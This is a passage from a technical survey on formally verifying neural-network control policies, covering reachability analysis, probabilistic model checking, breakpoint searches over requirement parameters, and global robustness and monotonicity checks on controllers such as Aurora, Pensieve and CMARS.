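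*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines symbolic reachability with the faster methods used for single networks. Its tool, CLIPPER, represents the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the policy and the transition model for each step. It encloses each nonlinear part of the transition model between two flat surfaces, much as a linear relaxation encloses a ReLU between two lines, and propagates bounds through the whole graph. If the bounds are too wide, it splits either a ReLU or the range of a state variable. The paper reports significant improvements over existing tools but still describes scalability as the central obstacle in the field.

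Kresse and colleagues simplify the policy instead. Their controllers divide the inputs into finitely many cells and give a fixed output for each, so the tool does not have to bound a network's output over a continuous region. Such controllers have matched conventional networks on difficult tasks, including control of a simulated humanoid.

### Template polyhedra

Reachability analysis can also prove a property for unlimited time. If every state in a newly computed set already belongs to one of the earlier sets, the system cannot reach any new states, and the union of the sets is an invariant. In the example system, [0, 2] leads to [0, 1.75], which lies inside [0, 2], so the analysis can stop after one step.

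With more variables, the sets have to be loose enough for this to happen but tight enough to exclude the bad states. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses template polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces. The user fixes the directions the faces point in, and the tool computes how far out each face has to be. For a direction δ, it solves a mixed-integer program that maximises δ·x′ over all states x in the current set and all permitted disturbances. The maximum is the offset d in the inequality δ·x′ ≤ d. The tool repeats this for every direction and every action the policy might take.

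Their cruise-control example shows why the directions matter. A policy controls a car following another along a straight road, and a crash occurs if the distance between them falls to zero. Suppose the following car is between 100 and 130 metres along the road, and the leading car is always 20 metres ahead. A rectangle records only the range of each car's position, 100 to 130 and 120 to 150, so it includes a state in which the following car is at 130 and the leading car is at 120.

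Octagons add diagonal faces, which bound the distance between the cars. But they also bound each car's position, and both cars keep moving forward, so the sets never stop changing. Bacci and colleagues therefore chose directions for the distance and the difference in speed, and left out the positions. With these directions, the analysis found an invariant that excludes every crash.

| Task | Policies proven safe | Average time |
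|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact measurements | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, measurements off by up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Rectangles were enough for the bouncing ball, but the other tasks needed custom directions. The cruise-control policies trained on episodes of at most 1,000 steps, but the proofs cover runs of any length. Although Bacci and colleagues also tried analysing each network separately and then using its output ranges in the transition model, this failed for every policy.

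Bacci and colleagues verified 5 of 22 policies as safe. The other 17 are not necessarily unsafe, although they describe them that way, because their method returns no definite answer when a computed set contains a bad state, and it also gives up after 300 seconds. The printed cruise-control setup also contains a mistake. Its starting region includes a car 30 metres behind the other and closing at 8 metres per second. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, that car needs about 32 metres to match the other's speed, so no policy could prevent a crash.

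"Template" means something different here than in DRLP. A DRLP template is a requirement whose open numbers people choose. A template polyhedron describes a set of states, and the tool computes its open numbers. The requirement that the cars never crash stays the same.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities given by the network. Such a policy may occasionally take almost any action, so requiring that it never fail is often too strict. A property can instead limit the probability of failure, for example to 1% within 100 decisions.

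If the number of states is finite and small enough, a probabilistic model checker can calculate this probability. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build the model by querying the policy in every state the policy can reach. In their example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to state C with probability 0.8 and "down" with probability 0.4. The probability of moving to C is therefore 0.3·0.8 + 0.7·0.4 = 0.52. Once every transition has a probability, the model checker Storm calculates the probability of reaching a bad state.

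The method works for networks of any size because it only needs their outputs. However, it requires discrete states and actions, and the policy must choose actions based only on the current state.

Gross and Spieker compared the full calculation with a common shortcut, which assumes that the policy always takes its most likely action. In a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full calculation gave 1. The 1 is the probability of a collision at some point in unlimited play, where even a policy with a 0.1% risk at every step would eventually collide. The probability of a collision within a time limit is more informative. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, both methods gave a 0.84 probability of a collision within 100 steps, but the full calculation took 1,325 seconds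 and the shortcut took 1.5.

Continuous state spaces have too many states to query one by one. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into template polyhedra and compute the lowest and highest probability of each action within each group. They then assume the least favourable probabilities throughout, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. They split any group in which the probabilities differ too much.

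The bound can be far above the true value. Suppose that in one group of states the probability of failing to brake lies between 0.01 and 0.1, and that any such failure causes a crash. Over six decisions in this group, the upper bound on the crash probability is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. If the policy's true probability of failing to brake is always close to 0.01, the true crash probability is about 1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.06.

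Bacci and Parker's results vary just as widely. For a bouncing ball over 20 decisions, one analysis with rectangles gave a bound of 0.63, while an analysis with octagons proved that the probability was 0. For cruise control over seven decisions, the bounds ranged from 0.62 after 29 minutes to 0.031 after 152 minutes. Checking an inverted pendulum over six decisions took about 70 minutes and gave a bound of 0.057. These were typically the most decisions they could check within three hours.

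## At which values does the verdict change?

Each of these methods returns a verdict on one concrete case, so an engineer who fills in a template with many values gets many verdicts. Often the verdict is "falsified" for every value up to some point and "proven" from there on. A value at which the verdict switches is a breakpoint, and an engineer can use it to measure how far a policy is from meeting a requirement. If Aurora fails the requirement to slow down whenever the sending ratio is at least 2, it matters whether it would pass with a threshold of 2.1 or only with one of 50.

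### Why some templates switch only once

A short theorem by Yang and colleagues accounts for the long runs. They call one property a relaxation of another if it must be true whenever the other is. According to the theorem, P′ ⇒ Q′ is a relaxation of P ⇒ Q if

P′ ⊆ P and Q ⊆ Q′.

In words, the new precondition admits no extra inputs, and the new postcondition accepts every output that the old one accepted.

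To prove this, suppose that a network N satisfies P ⇒ Q, and take any input x that satisfies P′. Since P′ lies inside P, x also satisfies P. N(x) therefore satisfies Q, and also Q′, because Q lies inside Q′. Hence N satisfies P′ ⇒ Q′. The argument assumes nothing else about N, so it applies to every network.

Counterexamples carry over in the opposite direction, from the weaker property to the stronger one. An input that refutes the weaker property satisfies P′, and therefore P, and its output lies outside Q′, and therefore outside Q.

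A template is nested if raising a parameter only weakens the property, or only strengthens it. In the shallow-buffer template, for example, raising c only removes sending ratios from the precondition, so the verdict can switch from falsified to proven but never back. A nested template therefore has at most one breakpoint per parameter, with the other parameters fixed.

An author can usually tell from the script whether a template is nested. If a parameter sets a single bound, moving it either only adds values or only removes them. If it sets several bounds, their changes must all make the property harder to satisfy or all make it easier, as with the single latency slack that Amir and colleagues use. The robustness template whose tolerance is always twice the disturbance does not meet this condition, because a larger disturbance makes the property harder to satisfy while a larger tolerance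 makes it easier. The theorem does not determine the effect of increasing both together.

### Boundaries with several parameters

Researchers in temporal logic had used the same idea for years. In *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012) extended signal temporal logic so that thresholds and time limits can be left open as parameters. A parameter has positive polarity if raising it makes the formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if raising it makes the formula harder to satisfy. Given a recorded signal, they look for all the parameter values at which it satisfies the formula.

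The edge of this set is a breakpoint with one parameter, a curve with two, and a surface with three. Engineers call such a curve or surface a Pareto front because, at any point on it, tightening one parameter means loosening another.

Asarin and colleagues tested a formula with three parameters, requiring that if a signal rises above a threshold, it must fall back below within a time limit and stay there for a certain period. They first tried to compute exactly the whole set of parameter values for which the signal satisfies the formula. With 16 samples of the signal, this took 84 seconds and produced 37,709 inequalities. With 32 samples, the computation timed out after ten minutes. When they searched only for the set's boundary, they could use all 1,024 samples. *Efficient Parametric Identification for STL* later presented a faster way to compute the whole set, which works through the formula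 piece by piece.

The search works by elimination. Suppose raising any parameter makes the formula easier to satisfy. If the signal satisfies the formula at one point, it also satisfies it wherever every parameter is at least as high. If the signal violates the formula at a point, it also violates it wherever every parameter is at least as low. The boundary runs through the remaining space, so the search tests a point there next. *Learning Pareto Front From Membership Queries* describes a general algorithm of this kind for any number of parameters.

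*A 2-Dimensional Binary Search for Integer Pareto Frontiers* (Gafni, 2021) shows that for two parameters on an n-by-n grid, the number of tests only has to grow in proportion to n. One simple way to do this is to follow the boundary. The search starts with the lowest value of the first parameter and the highest value of the second. After each test, it lowers the second parameter if the property holds and raises the first if it fails. Each test rules out a whole row or column, so a 100-by-100 grid takes at most 199 tests instead of 10,000.

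Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, used such searches to find requirements that nobody had written down. In one example, they wanted a simulated car with an automatic transmission to keep its engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and its speed below 120 miles per hour, but the simulation broke both limits. After they made the limits into parameters, their tool returned 4,858 rpm and 155 miles per hour. The tool fits the tightest limits to the runs simulated so far, looks for a new run that breaks them, and repeats until it finds none. That search can miss a run, so the limits are extensively tested but not proven.

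The order in which the tool tightens the parameters can change the answer. Another template states that the car cannot reach 100 miles per hour within τ seconds while the engine stays below π rpm. When Jin and colleagues tightened the time first, they got 12.2 seconds and 4,997 rpm. When they tightened the engine speed first, they got 49.9 seconds and 3,278 rpm. Both answers lie on the same boundary, but neither alone shows the trade-off between time and engine speed. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) criticises binary search in general because setting parameters one after another implicitly favours one of them.

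When a number in the precondition is left open, the question becomes under what conditions the system behaves well. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) automates the search for these conditions, trying short formulas first and longer ones only when necessary.

### How Reinfier searches

The number of queries matters more when verifying a network than when checking a recorded signal, because a network verifier may take hours for one case, while checking a signal usually takes a fraction of a second. Reinfier's FindBreakpoints procedure takes a template, a network, and a range and precision for each parameter. It steps through every parameter except the last at regular intervals and runs a binary search on the last one for each combination. For two parameters with 100 values each, this takes about 900 queries, far fewer than the 10,000 needed to test every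 combination, but several times as many as a walk along the boundary.

The binary search is easy to follow on the tent-shaped policy. Take the template

∀x: a ≤ x ≤ 2 ⇒ N(x) ≥ 0.6,

with a between 0 and 2 and a precision of 0.1. Raising a only removes inputs, so the template is nested. The search tests both ends of the range and then keeps halving the interval in which the verdict changes:

| Query | a | Verdict | Breakpoint lies between |
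|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | falsified | – |
| 2 | 2 | proven | 0 and 2 |
| 3 | 1 | proven | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | proven | 0 and 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | falsified | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.375 | proven | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 7 | 0.3125 | proven | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

The interval is now narrower than 0.1, so the search stops. The true breakpoint is 0.3, where N(x) = 2x reaches 0.6. A linear sweep from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 would take 21 queries. Binary search's advantage grows quickly with finer precision. At 0.001, it needs 13 queries and the sweep needs 2,001.

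Reinfier adds a shortcut not shown in the table. When a case is false, the search jumps to the parameter value given by the counterexample. In the fifth query, the verifier might return x = 0.29, where the output is 0.58. This input refutes every case with a up to 0.29, so the lower end of the interval can move to 0.29 instead of 0.25. If the verifier returns x = 0.25, the lower end moves no further than it would without the shortcut.

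The jump needs care when one parameter applies to several inputs, because their values in a counterexample may differ. In the shallow-buffer template, c is the lower limit for ten sending ratios. If the ratios in a counterexample range from 3 to 40, it refutes only the cases with c up to 3, so a jump to 40 could skip the breakpoint.

If the parameter is a limit on the output, no search is necessary because a mixed-integer solver can compute the breakpoint in one run. If nobody knows a sensible upper limit for a parameter, Reinfier can repeatedly multiply the value by a fixed factor until the verdict changes, then switch to a linear or binary search.

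The printed procedure does not handle the verdict "unknown". When the verifier cannot decide the midpoint, neither end of the interval moves, so the search would test the same midpoint repeatedly. This is likely to happen because cases near a breakpoint hold or fail by a small margin, and the verifier needs very tight bounds to decide them. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search for the largest harmless disturbance to an image. The search began with 20 values spaced 0.02 apart, then approached the point where the verdict changes from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query exceeded its one-hour limit. Timeouts were particularly common near that point.

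It is therefore best to report two numbers, the last value with a proof and the first with a counterexample. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) does this. Its search doubles the disturbance after each success until an attempt fails, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the two current limits. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) reports a single number for transformers. Its binary search treats every disturbance without a proof as too large, so the result is a safe lower limit. The true breakpoint may be higher, and a better verifier could raise the reported number for the same network.

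### When binary search misses the answer

Binary search depends on there being only one switch. The following template moves a window of fixed width along the input range of the tent-shaped policy:

∀x: m − 0.1 ≤ x ≤ m + 0.1 ⇒ N(x) ≥ 1.2.

The output is at least 1.2 for x from 0.6 to 1.8, so the property holds for m from 0.7 to 1.7 and fails on both sides. A search over m from 0.1 to 1.9 starts with the windows [0, 0.2] and [1.8, 2], and the property is false for both. Since the result is the same at both ends, FindBreakpoints does not search between them, and it misses an interval that covers more than half of the range. The printed procedure also adds an entry to its list of breakpoints at this stage, whether or not the results at the ends differ.

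Raising m moves both edges of the window, which removes inputs at the lower edge and adds new ones at the upper edge, so neither the original property nor the new one is a relaxation of the other. Asarin and colleagues warn that such a window, with a fixed size and an adjustable position, loses the monotonic behaviour their search depends on.

A linear sweep in steps of 0.1 finds the interval with 19 queries. If the engineer already knows a value that works, such as m = 1, a binary search on each side of it can locate the ends. This assumes that the values that work form a single interval, which is true here but not for every network.

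Each edge can instead have its own parameter, so that x ranges from p to q. The template is then nested in both parameters, and the property holds whenever p is at least 0.6 and q is at most 1.8. This boundary covers windows of every width.

### What are Aurora's breakpoints?

Yang and colleagues report breakpoints for four templates that they derived from the requirements for Aurora. The latency gradient is close to zero in all four.

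| Requirement | Breakpoint for c |
|---|---|
| Latency ratio at most 1.01, sending ratio from c to 100: Aurora eventually slows down | 50.11 |
| Same conditions: Aurora slows down at every decision | 50.11 |
| Latency ratio at most 1.01, sending ratio from 2 to 100: the output stays below c | 86 |
| Latency ratio at least c, sending ratio from 2 to 100: Aurora slows down at every decision | 98.07 |

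At a sending ratio of 50.11, only one packet in fifty gets through. Aurora is therefore certain to slow down on a link with a shallow buffer only if about 98% of its packets are lost. The original requirement put the threshold at 2, or 50%. The verdict "falsified" alone would not have revealed how far apart these values are. (Yang and colleagues also use this distance to steer training.)

The breakpoint describes the worst case. For every threshold below 50.11, there is at least one history for which Aurora does not slow down, but it may slow down for most of the others. The result from the fourth template therefore shows that Aurora is certain to slow down only when the latency ratio is very high. Yang and colleagues conclude that Aurora slows down only at such ratios, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

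The first two breakpoints are equal, so they provide no evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim that the comparison reveals safety to be the stricter requirement. Safety is stricter by definition, since a policy that always slows down also slows down eventually. If the check covered a single decision, the two requirements would be identical.

The fourth breakpoint, 98.07, cannot belong to the template as printed. That template has an upper limit of 1.01 on the latency ratio, so every case with c above 1.01 is trivially true and the verdict could not change at 98.07. The upper limit was probably meant to be 100, as in a related template.

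Yang and colleagues also plotted the verdicts for pairs of parameters. In one plot, the template requires Aurora to slow down when the latency gradient is between a and 100 and the latency ratio is between b and 100. This template is nested in both parameters, so raising a cannot raise the value of b at which the verdict changes. The plot contains a straight boundary. Nesting does not require this, so the straightness is a finding about Aurora.

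A second plot shows results for a property in which the latency gradient is exactly a, the latency ratio is exactly b, there is no packet loss, and Aurora must eventually speed up. Changing a or b replaces one set of inputs with another, so the theorem does not apply here. One straight boundary again separates the proven and falsified areas, although they could have formed a patchwork.

The two robustness plots, which each have a central zone of proven cases, are two-dimensional versions of the moving window. In each plot, a tiny box of inputs moves across the plane, and the output must stay within 0.5 of a fixed reference value. The property holds where Aurora's output happens to be close to that value. On a line that crosses the whole zone, the property is falsified at both ends, so a binary search would stop after checking them.

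### Using breakpoints to explain a policy

A breakpoint can also help explain which inputs drive a decision. Take the local robustness template, but disturb only one feature j:

∀x: |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| ≤ ε, and all other features equal those of x̂ ⇒ |N(x) − N(x̂)| ≤ δ.

Sensitivity measures how far the output can move for a given disturbance, so it is the breakpoint in δ when ε is fixed. Importance depends on the smallest disturbance that can move the output by a given amount, which is the breakpoint in ε when δ is fixed. A smaller value means a more important feature. For the tent-shaped policy, a disturbance of 0.1 can move the output by 0.2 at x̂ = 0.5 but only by 0.1 at x̂ = 1.5. Moving the output by 0.2 takes a disturbance of 0.1 at the first point and 0.2 at the second.

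A counterfactual explanation identifies the nearest input that would have led to a different decision. At x̂ = 0.5 the tent-shaped policy outputs 1, and the nearest input with an output of at least 1.6 is x = 0.8. The distance between them, 0.3, is the breakpoint of the template "no input within ε of x̂ produces an output of at least 1.6".

Yang and colleagues' general formulas for importance and counterfactuals state the condition backwards, requiring every input within ε of x̂ to produce the changed output. Because x̂ is one of these inputs and produces the original output, the property is false for every ε and has no breakpoint.

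In Yang and colleagues' experiments on Aurora, the latency gradient was the most important and most sensitive of the three measurements at all four inputs they tried. The order of the other two depended on the input. They suggest that the latency gradient ranked first because it was zero at all four inputs, so a small change could signal that a stable connection was becoming unstable. The ranking also depends on units, since a change of 0.1 on a real link may be a major event for the latency gradient but routine for the sending ratio. Dividing each disturbance by the normal variation of its feature would make the comparison fairer.

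For one input, Aurora's output was −1.119, so it slowed down. In the smallest change that made it speed up, the latency gradient could move by up to 2.20, the latency ratio by up to 1.20 and the sending ratio by up to 0.16. UINT, an earlier tool for explaining networking policies, had found the same three values.

Yang and colleagues also applied the idea to thresholds, starting with a requirement that Aurora slow down whenever the latency gradient is at least 0, the latency ratio at least 1 and the sending ratio at least 2. The smallest change that altered the verdict raised these limits by 0.60, 0.40 and 0.87. Aurora is thus certain to slow down at a sending ratio of 2.87, or about 65% packet loss, if delays are also long and growing. With short, steady delays, the sending-ratio threshold was 50.11. Aurora seems to respond to congestion mainly when it causes delay, which would explain why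 it performs badly on links with shallow buffers.

### A test that every network passes

Yang and colleagues also propose an "intuitiveness examination". It starts with a common-sense expectation, for example, that Aurora should be more likely to slow down when packet loss is higher. Reinfier steps through the values of a parameter and counts the breakpoints. The policy passes if there is at most one. Aurora passed on all four templates in the table above.

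No network could have failed the test for at most one breakpoint, because all four templates are nested. Raising c either removes inputs from the precondition or adds outputs to the postcondition, so by the relaxation theorem each template has at most one breakpoint, whatever the network has learned. For example, a policy that outputs r − 10, where r is the sending ratio, passes even though it slows down when packet loss is low and speeds up when it is high, the opposite of the desired behaviour. With r between c and 100, the requirement to slow down is false for every c up to 100, because r = 100 is always a counterexample, so there are no breakpoints.

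A second breakpoint would mean that at least one of the verdicts was wrong, which would reveal a fault in the tools. Looking for one could therefore be a way to check the verifier, but it provides no information about the policy.

The template is informative only if it is not nested. For example, all ten sending ratios could lie in a narrow band from c to c + 1, which moves upwards as c increases. A policy that slows down at 50% loss, speeds up at 80% and slows down again at 95% would then produce extra breakpoints and fail.

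Counting breakpoints is still not enough, because the perverse policy r − 10 has exactly one. It satisfies the requirement for every band below 10 and violates it for every band above. The test would also have to specify that the verdict changes from falsified at low loss to proven at high loss. Yang and colleagues' second plot, which uses exact latency values, comes closest to such a test. Monotonicity properties address the same expectation more directly by comparing the policy's outputs on two inputs.

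### Critical ε

Researchers have studied one type of breakpoint, the critical ε, on a larger scale, mostly in image classifiers. An image's critical ε is the largest disturbance for which the classifier provably keeps the correct label. The template is nested because a larger ε adds inputs without removing any.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues argue that checking networks at a single, fixed ε leaves out too much. Two networks may withstand that disturbance on the same share of images, even though one would fail if it were slightly larger and the other would not. They therefore estimated the critical ε for 2,301 combinations of image and network, using 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits and 200 possible values between 0.001 and 0.399.

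The search for the ε at which the verdict changes uses a variant of binary search that runs several queries at once. If the verifier proves the case for one ε, the search cancels any queries for smaller values, and if it finds a counterexample, the search cancels those for larger values. A search took 9,781 seconds on average with one query at a time, 6,717 seconds with two and 4,433 seconds with eight, although running eight used more than twice as much total processor time as running two.

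An ordinary binary search over 200 values should need at most eight queries, but the longest search took 74 because the verifier ran out of time or memory on so many values that the search had to keep trying others. In 61 of the 2,301 searches, such failures left a gap between the largest proven ε and the smallest falsified one. The gaps were larger for more complex networks that classify photographs and traffic signs.

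For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are much larger. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training images and new images. Training networks on deliberately disturbed images usually raised the critical values significantly, but most of the resulting distributions were no longer log-normal.

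The same kind of search works for other parameters. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searches for the lowest confidence at which a classifier's decisions withstand a given disturbance anywhere in the input space. For larger disturbances on one dataset, no valid input reached the confidence that the search returned, so the guarantee covered no decisions. A breakpoint search should therefore also check that some input satisfies the precondition at the value it reports.

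An engineer could apply the critical ε to a policy by sampling states from recorded runs and calculating how much sensor error the action withstands in each. The average could be misleading. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distribution of critical values usually differs significantly between digits. A congestion controller might likewise be robust in the calm conditions that make up most of a recording but not during heavy packet loss, so it would be worth calculating the distribution separately for each condition.

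## Can a property cover a whole range of states in one check?

A local robustness check covers only the neighbourhood of one state. Repeating it at a thousand recorded states still leaves the states between those neighbourhoods unverified. A verifier can cover every state in a region with one check if it treats the central state x̂ as a variable rather than a fixed parameter, and searches over both x̂ and the disturbance. diffRL, a tool by Zangooei and colleagues, does this for policies in computer networks.

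### One formula for two decisions

Write π(x) for the action that the policy chooses in state x. If the network outputs a quantity, π(x) is simply N(x). If it scores a few discrete actions, π(x) is the position of the winning action in an ordered list, such as a list of video bitrates from lowest to highest. diffRL checks properties of the form

∀x in X, for every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each feature i: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

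X is a region of states, and s is a shift that lies between lᵢ and uᵢ for each feature i. The function f compares the two actions, and d is the tolerance.

For robustness, every feature can shift by up to ε in either direction, and f(a, b) = |a − b|. This is local robustness, except that x̂ can be any state in X. For monotonicity, one feature can rise by up to ε while the others stay fixed. If the action should rise with that feature, f(a, b) = a − b measures how far it falls instead, and b − a is used if the action should fall as that feature rises.

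Several features can also shift together, as when packet loss and delay both rise. The formula can also compare two policies in the same state, which would find situations where a learned controller and a trusted older one disagree widely.

For the tent-shaped policy with X = [0, 1.9] and shifts from 0 to 0.1, the action never changes by more than 0.2, because the slope is never steeper than 2. One query can prove this for every state in X. The shift ε and the tolerance d are still parameters, and the template is nested in each of them. It is also nested in the size of X, because widening X only adds states.

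### Two linked copies of the network

To compare two decisions, diffRL gives the verifier two copies of the policy with the same weights. The first copy receives x and the second receives x + s. The verifier then searches for values of x and s that break the limit.

The verifier has to use the link between the two copies' inputs. When x rises by up to 0.1, the tent-shaped policy's action falls by at most 0.1. A tool that bounds the two copies separately finds only that each output lies between 0 and 2, so it cannot rule out a fall of 2.

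Katz and colleagues described this encoding in 2017, before diffRL, as a way to prove robustness for all inputs at once, but they could use it only on small networks. A companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), put the limit at a few dozen units, compared with several hundred for local robustness. The second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs. Fewer ReLUs also stay in one state across the wide input region, so the verifier has to split on more of them.

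Later work made the approach more practical. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) added links between the two copies beyond those joining their inputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) concluded that such checks were feasible, possibly because trained networks use far fewer combinations of ReLU states than are theoretically possible.

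A property about pairs of inputs can easily be too strict. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out that there are always inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels. A classifier required to give every pair of neighbouring inputs the same label would therefore fail at each boundary, however well it had learned. Their property requires the same label only when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs.

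A policy that chooses between discrete actions has the same problem, which diffRL solves with the tolerance d. Near a boundary, a video controller may switch to a neighbouring bitrate but not jump across several.

### Counting the forbidden pairs

If the output is a quantity, the verifier can compare the two copies' outputs directly. If the actions are discrete, the action each copy will choose isn't known in advance, so diffRL runs one query for each forbidden pair of actions. The query for the pair (i, j) checks whether any permitted x and s make the first copy choose action i and the second choose action j. This needs only linear comparisons between outputs, five per copy when there are six actions.

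The decomposition is exact. The property is false if at least one forbidden pair can occur, and true if none can.

The number of queries is easy to work out. Suppose there are n ordered actions, and the second action must not be d or more levels below the first. There are n − g pairs in which the action falls by exactly g levels. Adding these up for every g from d to n − 1 gives

(n − d) + (n − d − 1) + … + 1 = (n − d)(n − d + 1)/2.

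| Policy | Actions, n | Gap, d | Monotonicity queries | Robustness queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| CMARS, smaller action set | 15 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| CMARS, larger action set | 30 | 16 | 105 | 210 |

The formula matches the counts of 6, 28 and 105 queries that Zangooei and colleagues report. Robustness needs twice as many queries because it forbids jumps in both directions.

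These counts also don't match the general definition, which permits a difference of exactly d and forbids only larger ones. That definition would give 3, 21 and 91 monotonicity queries. The experiments instead treat a difference of exactly d as a violation. For Pensieve, the stated tolerance is three levels, but the forbidden pairs include a drop from 720p to 240p, which is exactly three levels, so the tolerance actually tested is two.

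### Pensieve: a smaller network is easier to check

Zangooei and colleagues used diffRL on three controllers, with a limit of ten minutes per query. The first was Pensieve, which chooses one of six bitrates for the next segment of a video. They checked three properties, each with shifts of up to 0.01:

- If measured throughput rises, the bitrate should not fall sharply.
- If more video is waiting in the playback buffer, the bitrate should not fall sharply.
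- Small changes to any of the inputs should not move the bitrate sharply in either direction.

Two networks, one with 103,174 weights and the other with 27,142, were trained, and copies of both were saved during training. They earned almost the same reward throughout, but the smaller network produced about 45% fewer unknown verdicts on the throughput property, which is a good reason to try a small network first.

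Training generally improved the larger network's results on this property, but a few violations remained at the end. Some forbidden pairs that a solver had ruled out at one stage of training became possible later, so a proof for one saved copy of the network does not carry over to the next.

The solvers decided most queries when each input stayed within the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more queries timed out at 100%. These percentages apply to each input separately, so the share of the whole input space covered is much smaller. Six of Pensieve's 25 inputs only record which bitrates are available, and Zangooei and colleagues assume that every bitrate is available. If the other 19 inputs are each limited to 60% of their range, the region contains 0.6¹⁹ of the full volume, or about 0.006%.

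Volume is a crude measure because many combinations of inputs would never occur in practice. The region's position matters more. The middle 60% leaves out the emptiest fifth of the buffer's range, but the buffer property is mainly meant to prevent risky choices when the buffer is nearly empty.

### CMARS: from 3 units to 29

CMARS divides radio capacity in a mobile network among groups of users called slices. Its 19 inputs, all scaled between 0 and 1, include signal quality and the demand from other slices. Zangooei and colleagues tested neural networks with two or three hidden layers and 15 or 30 possible allocations. One monotonicity property requires that more demand from other slices should not greatly increase a slice's allocation. Another requires that a worse signal should not greatly reduce the allocation, because a slice with poor reception needs more capacity to provide the same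 service.

The robustness results from the solver Gurobi were as follows:

| Policy | Forbidden pairs | Ruled out | Found possible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 allocations | 56 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 layers, 30 allocations | 210 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 layers, 15 allocations | 56 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| 3 layers, 30 allocations | 210 | 189 | 4 | 17 |

One possible pair is enough to refute the property, so all four policies fail it, although Zangooei and colleagues describe the two with 30 allocations as the most compliant. Gurobi also found at least one violation of each monotonicity property in every policy.

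The share of pairs ruled out is a poor guide to how serious the remaining violations are. The two-layer policy with 30 allocations has only two possible pairs, yet it produced the most striking counterexample. In a lightly loaded network, it allocates 3 units of capacity, but an input shift of no more than 0.001 raises this to 29. Measurement noise could easily cause a shift of that size.

In another counterexample, a two-layer policy with 15 allocations goes from 9 units to 1. The difference is 8, exactly the stated tolerance, so the general definition would have allowed it.

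The policy with 15 allocations did worse with the extra layer. Marabou, another of the solvers, found that 41 of the 56 forbidden pairs were possible. For the two-layer version, Gurobi decided every pair and found only 14 possible. The paper appears to compare only one trained policy of each design, so chance differences in training could account for part of the gap.

### Aurora: proven at 70%, falsified at 100%

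The version of Aurora in this study remembers three past decisions, which gives it nine inputs. diffRL compares the averages of Aurora's random actions directly and counts only a clear switch as a violation, from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25 or, for robustness, also the reverse. At exactly these averages, and with independent draws, the two random actions would go from speeding up to slowing down about 48% of the time. (The paper gives 40%, but its own formula yields 48%.)

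Zangooei and colleagues checked three properties, again with shifts of up to 0.01. Aurora should not switch from speeding up to slowing down because more packets arrive or because delays get shorter, and small changes to all the inputs should not reverse its decision. Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN all proved the three properties when each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range. Over the full range, Gurobi falsified all three and the other two timed out.

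With nine inputs, taking 70% of each range covers only about 4% of the full input volume. Every violation involves at least one reading in the outer 30% of its range, but such readings need not be unusual. On a link that loses no packets, the share of packets that arrive is 1, its highest possible value. When no queue has built up, the latency ratio is also 1, its lowest possible value. If the ranges extend to these limits, the proofs at 70% leave out uncongested connections as well as badly congested ones.

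The template's larger regions contain its smaller ones, so the result for each property changes only once, somewhere between 70% and 100% coverage. A binary search could find that point, though queries near 100% would probably take the longest.

No solver was best on all three controllers. Marabou could not read Pensieve's network. On the throughput property for the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the queries that Gurobi or α,β-CROWN could decide were decided by only one of them. Gurobi did better here than α,β-CROWN's competition record would suggest, possibly because the paper lists only a CPU and α,β-CROWN is designed to take advantage of GPUs.

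### Did earlier work check only single points?

Zangooei and colleagues contrast their symbolic properties with the "point properties" of earlier work, in which they say the state and the reference action are both fixed constants. This description fits local robustness, but not the requirements that Eliyahu and colleagues wrote for Aurora. Their shallow-buffer requirement, for example, covers a region of thirty-dimensional histories, although it is narrow in twenty of those dimensions.

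The earlier requirement fixed the acceptable action, since Aurora has to slow down everywhere in the region. An engineer can write such a requirement only where the right action is clear, which usually means extreme conditions such as heavy loss. At moderate loss, it may be unclear whether Aurora should speed up or slow down, but it is still reasonable to expect that Aurora will not reverse its decision because one reading changed by 0.01. Symbolic properties let an engineer check this without deciding which action is right.

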